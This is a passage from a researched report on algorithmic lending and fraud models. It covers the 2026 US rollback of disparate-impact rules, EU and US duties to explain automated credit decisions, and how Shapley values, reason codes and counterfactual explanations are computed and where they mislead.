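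Upstart's case is unusual because the company let outsiders measure the gap and look for a remedy, and then published the disagreement. An advocacy group's test raised the question, and an outcome audit with full access to the data answered it. But the monitor's findings were not binding, so only Upstart could decide whether to change the model.

### The federal rule of April 2026

On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the disparate-impact standard from Regulation B, effective July 21. The rule followed an April 2025 executive order in which President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Under the new wording, a neutral practice doesn't violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act just because of its effects. A neutral input is still illegal if a lender designs or applies it as a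 proxy to intentionally advantage or disadvantage a protected group.

The change matters a lot for models because a training algorithm has no intentions. Both versions of the law prohibit a lender from including college default rates in order to keep out Black applicants. But the new version allows a lender to include them to improve predictions, even if it knows about the racial gap and has an equally accurate model without that gap.

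The table applies the laws to one model with approval rates of 60 and 42 percent for two groups, a gap that nobody intended. The lender has chosen not to use an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

| Loan and law | July 20, 2026 | July 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal loan, Regulation B | Possibly illegal | Legal |
| Mortgage, Fair Housing Act | Possibly illegal | Possibly illegal |
| Personal loan, law of a state that recognises disparate impact | Possibly illegal | Possibly illegal |

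The model's inputs, scores and refusals are the same before and after the change, but by the standard in Regulation B it went from misaligned to aligned overnight because the government changed what it expects of lenders. An audit that reports only a ratio of 0.70 would still be correct, but one that reports a "violation" has to give the law and the date. Lenders that want their models to remain compliant under a future government have a reason to keep measuring the gap.

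The FTC, which also enforces the credit act against some lenders, took the same position on August 7. It will no longer bring disparate-impact claims of any kind. It will still pursue intentional discrimination under the credit act (Husch Blackwell, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, 2026). The commissioners approved the policy 2–0. The FTC also agreed to loosen some obligations in earlier settlements involving the car dealers Napleton and Passport Auto Group and a person formerly associated with a third dealer.

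Mortgages remain different because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The US housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation in January 2026, but an agency can't overturn the court's interpretation of the statute.

### Arguments over the rule

The CFPB's main argument is based on the text of the credit act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The bureau reads this as a ban on treating people differently because of those characteristics. In the 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that a law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to the mindset of the people acting. The Fair Housing Act does this by forbidding people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit act has no obvious equivalent, which is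 the strongest point in the rule's favour.

Opponents answer that everyone involved understood the act differently for half a century. NCLC points out that the Senate and House reports on the 1970s legislation endorsed the effects test from employment law. Regulation B included the test from 1977, federal agencies applied it under both parties, and Congress amended the act several times without objecting. The courts will have to decide how much weight to give this history against the act's text. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they owe no deference to either the CFPB's current reading or the old regulation.

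The policy arguments are about what a disparity proves. The FTC argues that racial gaps often have causes outside the institution, and that almost every practice affects some groups more than others. Lenders didn't create their applicants' differences in wealth and schooling. But the old standard never made a gap illegal by itself, since a lender could justify it. The FTC responds that this business defence offers little real protection, so companies pay attention to race to avoid liability. That may be true of some companies, but if the state's allegations are right, Earnest never checked for racial gaps.

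The FTC also says that claims of intentional discrimination are enough because courts are experienced at seeing through excuses. This argument is more persuasive for a loan officer than for a model. A judge can ask why an officer turned down one applicant and not another with the same record. But if a lender trains a model on past loans and keeps whatever reduces prediction error, the model may turn people down without any hidden motive for a court to find.

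Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington in late May, according to WRE News' *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB* (2026). The alliance argues that the rule conflicts with the act, that the CFPB analysed costs and benefits inadequately, and that the 32-day comment period was too short for a proposal that drew more than 60,000 comments. It also disputes the acting director's authority to issue the rule. It didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds.

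The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them. Both suits also challenge the parts of the rule that narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups.

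### State enforcement

States can still act under their own laws, and NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may violate state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

States can also enforce the federal credit act, as Gray and colleagues note, but the new rule makes that less useful. Massachusetts argued that Earnest's college default rate violated the federal act and therefore state consumer law, and, separately, that it was an unfair practice under state law. In a similar case today, a lender would cite the new Regulation B against the first argument, but the second would be largely unaffected.

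A national lender may now face conflicting demands. Massachusetts might expect it to look for a model with a smaller racial gap, while the FTC regards decisions made for that purpose as discrimination. The FTC acknowledges that its policy doesn't override state law, but says that complying with state law won't necessarily protect a company from federal action. Dropping a weakly predictive input for all applicants is probably the safest way to satisfy both, since the lender can defend that choice without mentioning race.

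California's legislature responded with AB 801, the California Fair Lending Examination Act. The bill would require the state's financial regulator to examine banks, credit unions and home lenders under its authority at least once every four years, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Examiners would check compliance with state civil rights law and the federal credit and housing acts. LegiScan's *CA AB801* lists the Assembly's last recorded vote on August 26, 2026. The bill then went to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had until the end of September to sign or veto it. If the bill became law, these lenders face regular examinations even when nobody has complained. A student loan company like Earnest, which is neither a bank nor a home lender, would apparently not be covered.

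## What the law requires to be explained

Massachusetts investigators could read Earnest's internal policies and chat messages, but the applicants Earnest refused were entitled only to a short list of reasons. Most legal duties to explain a model similarly require explaining one decision to one person. Such an explanation can reveal an error in that person's file, but finding a gap between groups requires comparing many decisions, and few of these laws give anyone the means to do that.

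| Duty | Who tells whom | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | The lender tells the applicant | The main reasons for a refusal |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | The lender tells the applicant | The credit score it used and who supplied the credit report |
| Guidance on model risk (US, not binding) | A bank's modellers tell its own reviewers | Evidence that the model performs as intended |
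| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Whoever makes an automated decision tells the person affected | How it used the person's data |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The organisation using a high-risk system tells the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | The platform tells users, auditors, regulators and researchers | Ranking criteria, risk assessments and data |

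### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses credit or worsens the terms of an existing account must send an adverse action notice, which either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The lender has 30 days to do this for a completed application. The official interpretation of Regulation B, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must include any factor that was a main reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The interpretation gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

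The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Applicants can guess the direction of a familiar factor like this, but if the factor is the age of a car, they may not know whether a new car or an old one that is paid off counts in their favor.

Congress wanted these notices to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit, and to discourage lenders from discriminating. They serve the first aim better. In a hypothetical example, a lender gives "time in current job" as the main reason to 12 percent of the white applicants it refuses and 30 percent of the Black applicants it refuses. Every notice is accurate, but applicants can't see this difference from their own notices.

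Someone with all of a lender's refusal notices could compare the reasons it gave different applicants. Outsiders can make this comparison by race for mortgages, because most large mortgage lenders must report refusals to the government with the applicant's race and the reasons. No such public record exists for personal loans or credit cards.

### The two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB used to explain how these rules applied to machine learning. Its *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) said lenders could not use a model if it was too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. Lenders could not defend themselves by saying they didn't understand their own model. A footnote added that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to check the approximation, which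 might be impossible for the least interpretable models.

A second circular, CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), stated that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample forms if it wasn't the real one. In an example reported in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods.

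The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It objected to guidance that adds to companies' compliance burden and said it was cutting back enforcement, but it did not argue that either circular had misread the law.

The duty is therefore unchanged. NCLC (2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official interpretations, and that courts can still find the reasoning in a withdrawn document persuasive. The warning about ticking the nearest reason also has a basis in the regulation's commentary. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists two other main changes in the 2026 rule that ended disparate-impact claims under Regulation B, and neither concerns these notices.

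Lenders no longer have the clearest statement that an approximate explanation needs checking, and they have less reason to fear the federal bureau if they don't check. This matters because an inaccurate notice is hard to detect from outside the lender. An applicant who is told that the reason was "income" has no way to discover that the model's output depended mostly on something else.

### Credit reports and the right to dispute them

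The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the data behind a decision. It requires a company that turns someone down partly because of a credit report to disclose any credit score it used and name the agency that supplied the report. The company must also tell the person that they have 60 days to get a free copy and that they can dispute any errors. Lenders must generally give a similar notice to borrowers they approve on much worse terms than many other customers because of a credit report.

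People can use these rights to find a false record, such as a loan that belongs to someone with the same name, but not to find out whether a model treats correct records badly. Someone with little credit history who asks for a free copy of their report will get a short, accurate one with nothing to dispute.

The act also requires the notice to state that the credit agency did not make the decision and can't explain it. Regulation B requires the lender to explain it. The CFPB interprets the regulation to mean that listing the factors that lowered the credit score isn't enough, because the lender's own model may have relied on something else.

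### What bank supervisors expect

Banks also explain their models internally. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes good practice as having a model challenged by independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They test whether the model performs as intended and compare its predictions with what later happened. Where the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the guidance suggests using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others.

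These checks can find where a model doesn't do what the bank intended. If a model predicted that 4 percent of a group of borrowers would default and 7 percent did, the reviewers should notice. Selective labels would still limit what they learn about applicants the bank refused.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. An applicant's loss counts only to the extent that the bank also loses money, for example through a lawsuit. A bank could follow every recommendation without comparing approval rates between men and women.

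A bank could also ignore the guidance's recommendations, because the regulators say they won't criticise a bank just for not following them. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI but covers other machine learning models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also rescinded 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and said the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

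### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The hard question for credit scores was whether a score counts as a decision, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law.

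When a credit agency calculates the score and a bank refuses the loan, the applicant might not get an explanation from either. The agency could say that it made no decision, and the bank could say that it doesn't know how the score was calculated.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or reject a customer. According to passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court worried that companies could otherwise escape the law by splitting a decision between them.

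The ruling weakens a common defence, used by both the Swedish and Danish welfare agencies, that a human always makes the final decision. If staff nearly always follow a score, their involvement may carry little legal weight. But fraud models usually select people for investigation, and investigators then clear many of them. The judgment doesn't settle whether being investigated affects someone significantly enough for the ruling to apply.

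### Dun & Bradstreet and the explanation that didn't fit

The second case began when an Austrian operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information she received showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the rating it was supposed to explain.

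An Austrian court had already found that the company owed CK more information, and a second court appointed an expert to work out what it should provide. The expert proposed giving CK the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated in the same way over a year, so that CK could check the formula.

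The CJEU chose a different standard, under which CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that a company could instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

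Suppose an applicant scores 560 and needs 600. The company might explain that two more years at the same address would have raised the score to 590, and that one fewer missed payment would have raised it to 610. The applicant then knows that they would have reached 600 without the missed payment, and can check whether it happened.

This kind of explanation rescores one person with a changed input, and it could expose discrimination if the company changed the right one. The expert's list of kinds of data included sex, and a statement that CK would have passed if recorded as a man would have been strong evidence. But the court only suggested this kind of explanation, and a company that chooses which inputs to vary can choose harmless ones. Even an honest answer about sex would cover only CK and would not test proxies for sex.

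Explanations that are easy to understand can be hard to check. A layperson can follow "one fewer missed payment" but can't verify it, and the formula that an expert could verify would mean nothing to the layperson. The Austrian court feared that without some check, companies could give false information.

The CJEU ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a law like Austria's, which excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An authority with the formula and other people's scores could detect a false explanation. It could also look for differences between groups, but the ruling doesn't require it to.

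### The AI Act's categories

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for uses it lists as high-risk, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. The GDPR may still apply when a bank's fraud model blocks a customer's card payment, if the effect on the customer is serious enough.

Public benefits have their own entry, which covers systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. This entry doesn't include the exception for financial fraud. Amsterdam's model, which screened new applications, would probably have been covered. Rotterdam's is less certain, because the city could have argued that the model only chose whom to investigate and that caseworkers judged eligibility afterwards. The act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, but never ones that profile people, as Rotterdam's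 did.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by most high-risk systems a right to an explanation if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

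The act also requires checks that are more likely to reveal a pattern of bias. Developers must examine their training data for bias, and may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. Before first using a system, lenders and public bodies must assess its risks to fundamental rights and identify the groups it is likely to affect. But most of the resulting evidence goes to regulators, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish error rates by group.

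These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved the date for credit scoring and public benefits to December 2, 2027. The amendments postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification, so people probably can't use the new right before then either. Even after that date, private lenders' existing systems are exempt until their design changes significantly.

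### What platforms must disclose

The Digital Services Act requires companies to tell outsiders more than the credit laws do. Platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They don't have to disclose the weights, so a platform could truthfully list likes, replies and reports without revealing how much each one counts, even though changing a single weight can change which post comes first.

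The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Few people are likely to switch to it, and Meta switched some who did back to the profiled feed. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered the company to stop doing this to Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram. Auditors can also use the option to compare the two feeds on the same account.

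These platforms must assess every year how their design, including their recommenders, contributes to risks such as harm to minors or to public debate. Outside auditors then check their compliance, and the platforms publish the reports with confidential parts removed. Because the platforms write the assessments and pay the auditors, the credibility of the reports depends heavily on whether anyone else can test their claims.

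That is the purpose of the rules on data access. Since October 29, 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request a platform's internal data to study these risks. The data could include the results of the platform's own experiments, but the law doesn't let researchers order a new one. A platform can object that the data would reveal trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Access like this could have let researchers learn from Meta's records about the emergency changes it made during the 2020 election.

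The European Commission has used the act to challenge both platforms' secrecy and their design. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid checkmark, its archive of advertisements and its failure to give researchers access to public data. In January 2026 it widened an investigation of X to cover the move to a recommender based on Grok, the AI model of X's sister company. In February it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, naming endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. TikTok can contest the finding, which isn't a ruling. A platform can't use high engagement figures to show that it meets the standard applied there, because heavy use is part of the complaint.

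### Does explaining a fraud model help fraudsters?

The Swedish and Danish agencies argued that people could use an explanation of a fraud model to avoid detection. This argument is somewhat persuasive for inputs and thresholds, because someone who knows them may be able to change the inputs without changing their conduct. The model then misses more fraud, and investigators spend more of their time on honest people who didn't know the rules.

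US lenders have had to disclose the real reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, even though applicants, like fraudsters, have an incentive to look better than they are. The best way for applicants to improve their payment record is to pay on time, so disclosing that input encourages the behaviour the lender wants. Many inputs to fraud models have no such link to honesty and are easy to change, so a rule that works for credit reasons doesn't automatically suit fraud models.

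Secrecy also protects less than its defenders suggest, because people can learn how a system works from its results. Publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's ranking before the press revealed its weights. Determined fraudsters can learn in the same way, while an honest person who has been flagged once has little to learn from.

The case for secrecy is weakest for error rates. Suppose an agency reports that 700 of the 1,000 women it flagged last year had done nothing wrong, compared with 550 of the 1,000 men. Publishing these figures would expose a possible problem with how the model treats women without disclosing any input, weight or threshold that would help anyone cheat. The agency could calculate them from investigations it has already completed, although false positive rates would also require random checks.

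Detection rates deserve more caution, because if an agency announced that it missed 80 percent of fraud, more people might attempt it, and figures by group could show organised criminals where checks are weakest. An agency could reasonably give such figures only to an auditor, or publish them after it has replaced the model. Figures for very small groups also need care, because a count of two or three people may identify them.

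A threshold is of little use to someone who can't calculate their own score, but publishing it together with the inputs and weights could make the model easy to evade. An agency that withholds all of these can still let a regulator or court examine them in confidence, which is how the CJEU handles trade secrets. The GDPR also lets countries pass laws that limit the right to an explanation to protect other interests, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Refusing to release any information about a fraud model, including its error rates, would be hard to justify under that test.

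## How explanations of single decisions are computed and where they mislead

A US lender that refuses credit must state its main reasons, but a boosted-tree model produces only a score. Lenders commonly use feature attribution to work back from the score to the reasons. The calculation involves several choices that can change the reasons a customer reads.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the most common attribution in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In a model, the inputs take the place of the members:

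φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The model has d inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the d inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in expected output from adding input i to S.

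Suppose an applicant has two risk factors, A and B. The model estimates the risk of default as 0.10 with neither factor, 0.30 with only A, 0.20 with only B and 0.60 with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B first, then A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.60. Together the factors raise the risk by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits that extra 0.20 equally between them.

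This makes a Shapley value easy to misread. If the lender accepts risks of up to 0.25, it would approve the applicant without A, because the model's output would then be 0.20. Subtracting A's Shapley value of 0.30 from 0.60 gives 0.30, which wrongly implies that the lender would still reject the applicant.

An exact calculation requires the model's output for every possible set of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of sets. Twenty inputs give about a million sets, and the 315 inputs in Rotterdam's model give a 95-digit number of sets. General-purpose software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets.

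TreeSHAP, published by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, computes Shapley values faster for tree models. Each path through a tree involves only a few inputs, so the others can't affect where it leads. The algorithm goes down the branches once, counting how many sets of inputs of each size would lead to each end point, instead of trying the sets one by one. A boosted model's score is the sum of its trees' outputs, so its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values. These usually explain the raw score, before the model converts it to a probability.

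The attributions for trees also seem stable. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) ranked the inputs by Shapley value on 30 resamples of a public dataset of 590,540 card transactions. Agreement between the rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.99 for boosted trees and 0.50 for a recurrent neural network. An unstable ranking is a poor basis for explaining a decision to a customer, although stability alone does not make a ranking correct.

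### From attributions to reason codes

Lenders turn attributions into reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "length of employment". The lender compares the applicant with a baseline, ranks the inputs by how much each raised the predicted risk, and translates the top few into these phrases. US rules discourage giving more than four reasons.

The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders compare an applicant with the average applicant or with applicants who barely passed. In a made-up model, each missed payment adds 0.10 to the risk and each tenth of the credit limit in use adds 0.03. One applicant has missed two payments and uses 90 percent of the limit.

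| Baseline | Missed payments | Credit in use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (1 missed payment, 50% in use) | 0.10 | 0.12 | Credit in use |
| People who just passed (0.2 missed payments, 40% in use) | 0.18 | 0.15 | Missed payments |

The model and the applicant are the same in both rows, and a lender could honestly give either answer.

The ranking of reasons for a decision also depends on how the lender groups the model's inputs. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for the research organisation FinRegLab, point out that a complex model may treat mortgage payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate inputs. If each of these adds 0.02 to someone's risk and credit use adds 0.04, credit use ranks first among single inputs, but late payments rank first, with 0.06, if the lender groups them. The more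 inputs a model has, the more information the lender loses by reducing them to four phrases.

### What it means to leave an input out

A credit model usually can't run if the applicant's income is missing, so the software has to fill it in. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in missing inputs.

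The choice matters most when inputs are correlated. Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment. They all live in the north of a city, and everyone else lives in the south. The model ignores where applicants live and gives a risk of 0.30 to those who have missed a payment and 0.10 to the rest. This table explains the score of someone from the north.

| How the software fills the gap | Missed payment | Neighbourhood |
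|---|---|---|
| With fixed values (no missed payment, south) | 0.20 | 0 |
| With values from random applicants | 0.10 | 0 |
| With values from applicants who match this one on the known inputs | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the neighbourhood gets half the attribution although the model never uses it, because we can tell that someone has missed a payment if they live in the north. Giving the neighbourhood as a reason for refusal would be false, but the attribution could still help an auditor who wants to know which inputs carry the same information.

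Drawing values from random applicants avoids that error but creates combinations that no real applicant has, such as living in the south and having a missed payment. The training data included no such applicants, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. If the two inputs were unrelated, the last two methods would give the same answer.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, some of whom work for the fraud detection company Feedzai, found that no version did best on every technical measure. Replacing missing inputs with zeros, a common shortcut, produced rankings that agreed poorly with those from versions based on real data. TreeSHAP also has more than one version, so two exact calculations on the same model can give different results.

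### When methods disagree

LIME, the best-known method that doesn't use Shapley values, makes small changes to one person's data, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation tools, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted towards approving it. The team then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across different types of model. In a follow-up study, 24 data scientists looked at conflicting explanations and said which they would trust. In 86 percent of the answers, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite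 method, or didn't know what to do.

Blattner and colleagues measured the same problem on credit models. They used each tool to find the four inputs that did most to explain each refusal, then counted how many of those inputs each pair of tools had in common.

| Tools compared | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools using Shapley values | 2.4 of 4 | 1.3 of 4 |
| Two tools using LIME | 1.1 of 4 | 0.3 of 4 |

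Some of this disagreement is harmless. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 categories, such as loan balance or severe late payment, the figures for complex models rose to 1.8 and 1.5. Different inputs from the same category might give a customer the same reason code, although broad categories also make agreement by chance more likely.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This would reduce confusion for engineers, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. A model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations misleading.

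### A limit on what attributions can show

Even a correct attribution may not answer the question someone has. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a family of methods that includes Shapley values. In these methods, the attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score, and if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect.

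Take three made-up models that use only income, with equal numbers of people at each income level. The applicant earns €30,000.

| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| €30,000 (the applicant) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| €40,000 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| €50,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Attribution to income | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 |

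If the applicant earned €10,000 more, the risk would fall in Model 1, rise in Model 2 and stay the same in Model 3. The attribution is identical in all three, so it can't show whether a raise would help.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to judge whether a model responds to an input near a given person. Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when the model does respond, and specificity is the chance of answering no when it doesn't. If both have to hold for every model in the class, then:

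sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof covers classes of models flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, such as neural networks, but not linear models. If the lender were known to use a linear model, only Model 1 would fit.

This is a worst-case result, and explanations of real models might be more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. In almost all the tests, Shapley values did little better than guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the input affected the output locally at all. Simpler methods that use only small changes to the inputs, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. The tests didn't include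 boosted trees.

They recommend changing the input and running the model again instead, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a 5 percent change in some inputs can move the output by more than 1 percent, in a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. By their formula, five random trials give a 92 percent chance of detecting this for one input. For ten inputs that may act in combination, the auditor needs roughly 20,000 trials. An auditor with access to the model can run that many, but a refused customer usually gets only one score.

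Attributions can still help find faults. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks. Part of the paper came out of work at Arthur, a company that sells explanation tools. Suppose an attribution shows that a default model relies heavily on the number of collection letters sent to a borrower. Lenders send these letters after a missed payment, so the model has probably learned from information it won't have when someone applies. Even an imprecise attribution can reveal this problem, and an engineer can confirm it by removing the input and testing again.

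### FinRegLab's tests on credit models

The FinRegLab study tested whether explanation tools work on models much like those lenders use. Blattner and colleagues trained the models on credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012, with 652 inputs for the complex models. They drew a random sample of 3,000 applicants whom their boosted-tree model would have refused for having a predicted default risk above 10 percent. Tools from several companies and some free tools then selected four inputs to explain each refusal.

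No one knows the true reasons for such a score, so the researchers tested the explanations indirectly. They looked for the other applicants most similar to the refused one on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse these people too. They also changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

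| How the tool chose the four inputs (complex models) | Similar applicants the model accepted | Change in predicted risk | Refused applicants who would now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values that raised the risk most | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

So Shapley values carried information about these models, which suggests that the theorem's worst case is not typical of credit scoring. They also outperformed a harder baseline, in which the researchers changed the input most closely correlated with each one the Shapley values identified. But even with the best tools, changing four inputs rarely reversed the decision.

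The results also depended on how a company used the Shapley values. Two tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list an input that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With one of them, the model accepted 24 percent of the similar applicants. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, where changing the four inputs it picked lowered the predicted risk by 12 points on average, compared with 7 for the inputs whose Shapley values raised the risk most. A lender therefore has to test a tool on the model it uses.

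The credit bureau hid the names of some inputs, so the study could not test whether the reason codes shown to customers would have been accurate. The models had also never been used to make decisions about real people, so the study shows what the tools can do but is not evidence of a failure in a working system.

### "You would have been approved if"

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), and the EU's Court of Justice has since suggested something similar for credit scores. The software looks for the smallest change that works:

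minimise distance(x, x′) subject to risk(x′) ≤ cut-off

Here x is the applicant's data and x′ is the altered version. For the applicant with two risk factors and a cut-off of 0.25, removing A lowers the risk to 0.20, while removing B lowers it only to 0.30. The explanation therefore says that the lender would have approved the loan without A. Unlike the conclusion from subtracting A's Shapley value, this is true of the model, because the software ran the model on the altered data.

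Which change counts as smallest depends on how the company measures distance. If an applicant would pass with either €4,000 more income or one fewer missed payment, the company has to decide which change is smaller. The applicant can act only on income, because a missed payment can't be undone.

Advice based on a correct explanation can still fail. The lender may retrain the model or lower its cut-off before the applicant returns. Changing one input can also change others. Blattner and colleagues give the example of someone who pays off a credit card by taking out a personal loan, which could cancel much of the benefit. Some inputs correlate with good repayment without causing it, so an applicant who changes them may be approved without becoming a safer borrower.

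In the FinRegLab study, companies were asked to find a realistic way for each of the 3,000 applicants to be approved within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. The table gives averages across the tools.

| Model | Inputs to change | Applicants who would pass | Changes larger than any seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
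| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Complex neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

For the boosted trees, the most successful tool got 98 percent of applicants approved, but it changed an average of 235 inputs per applicant. The least successful changed four and got 7 percent approved. Many of those 235 inputs would move together in practice, since paying down one card affects several measures of debt, so an applicant would need to take fewer than 235 separate steps. Some applicants were so far from the cut-off that no realistic advice would have helped them.

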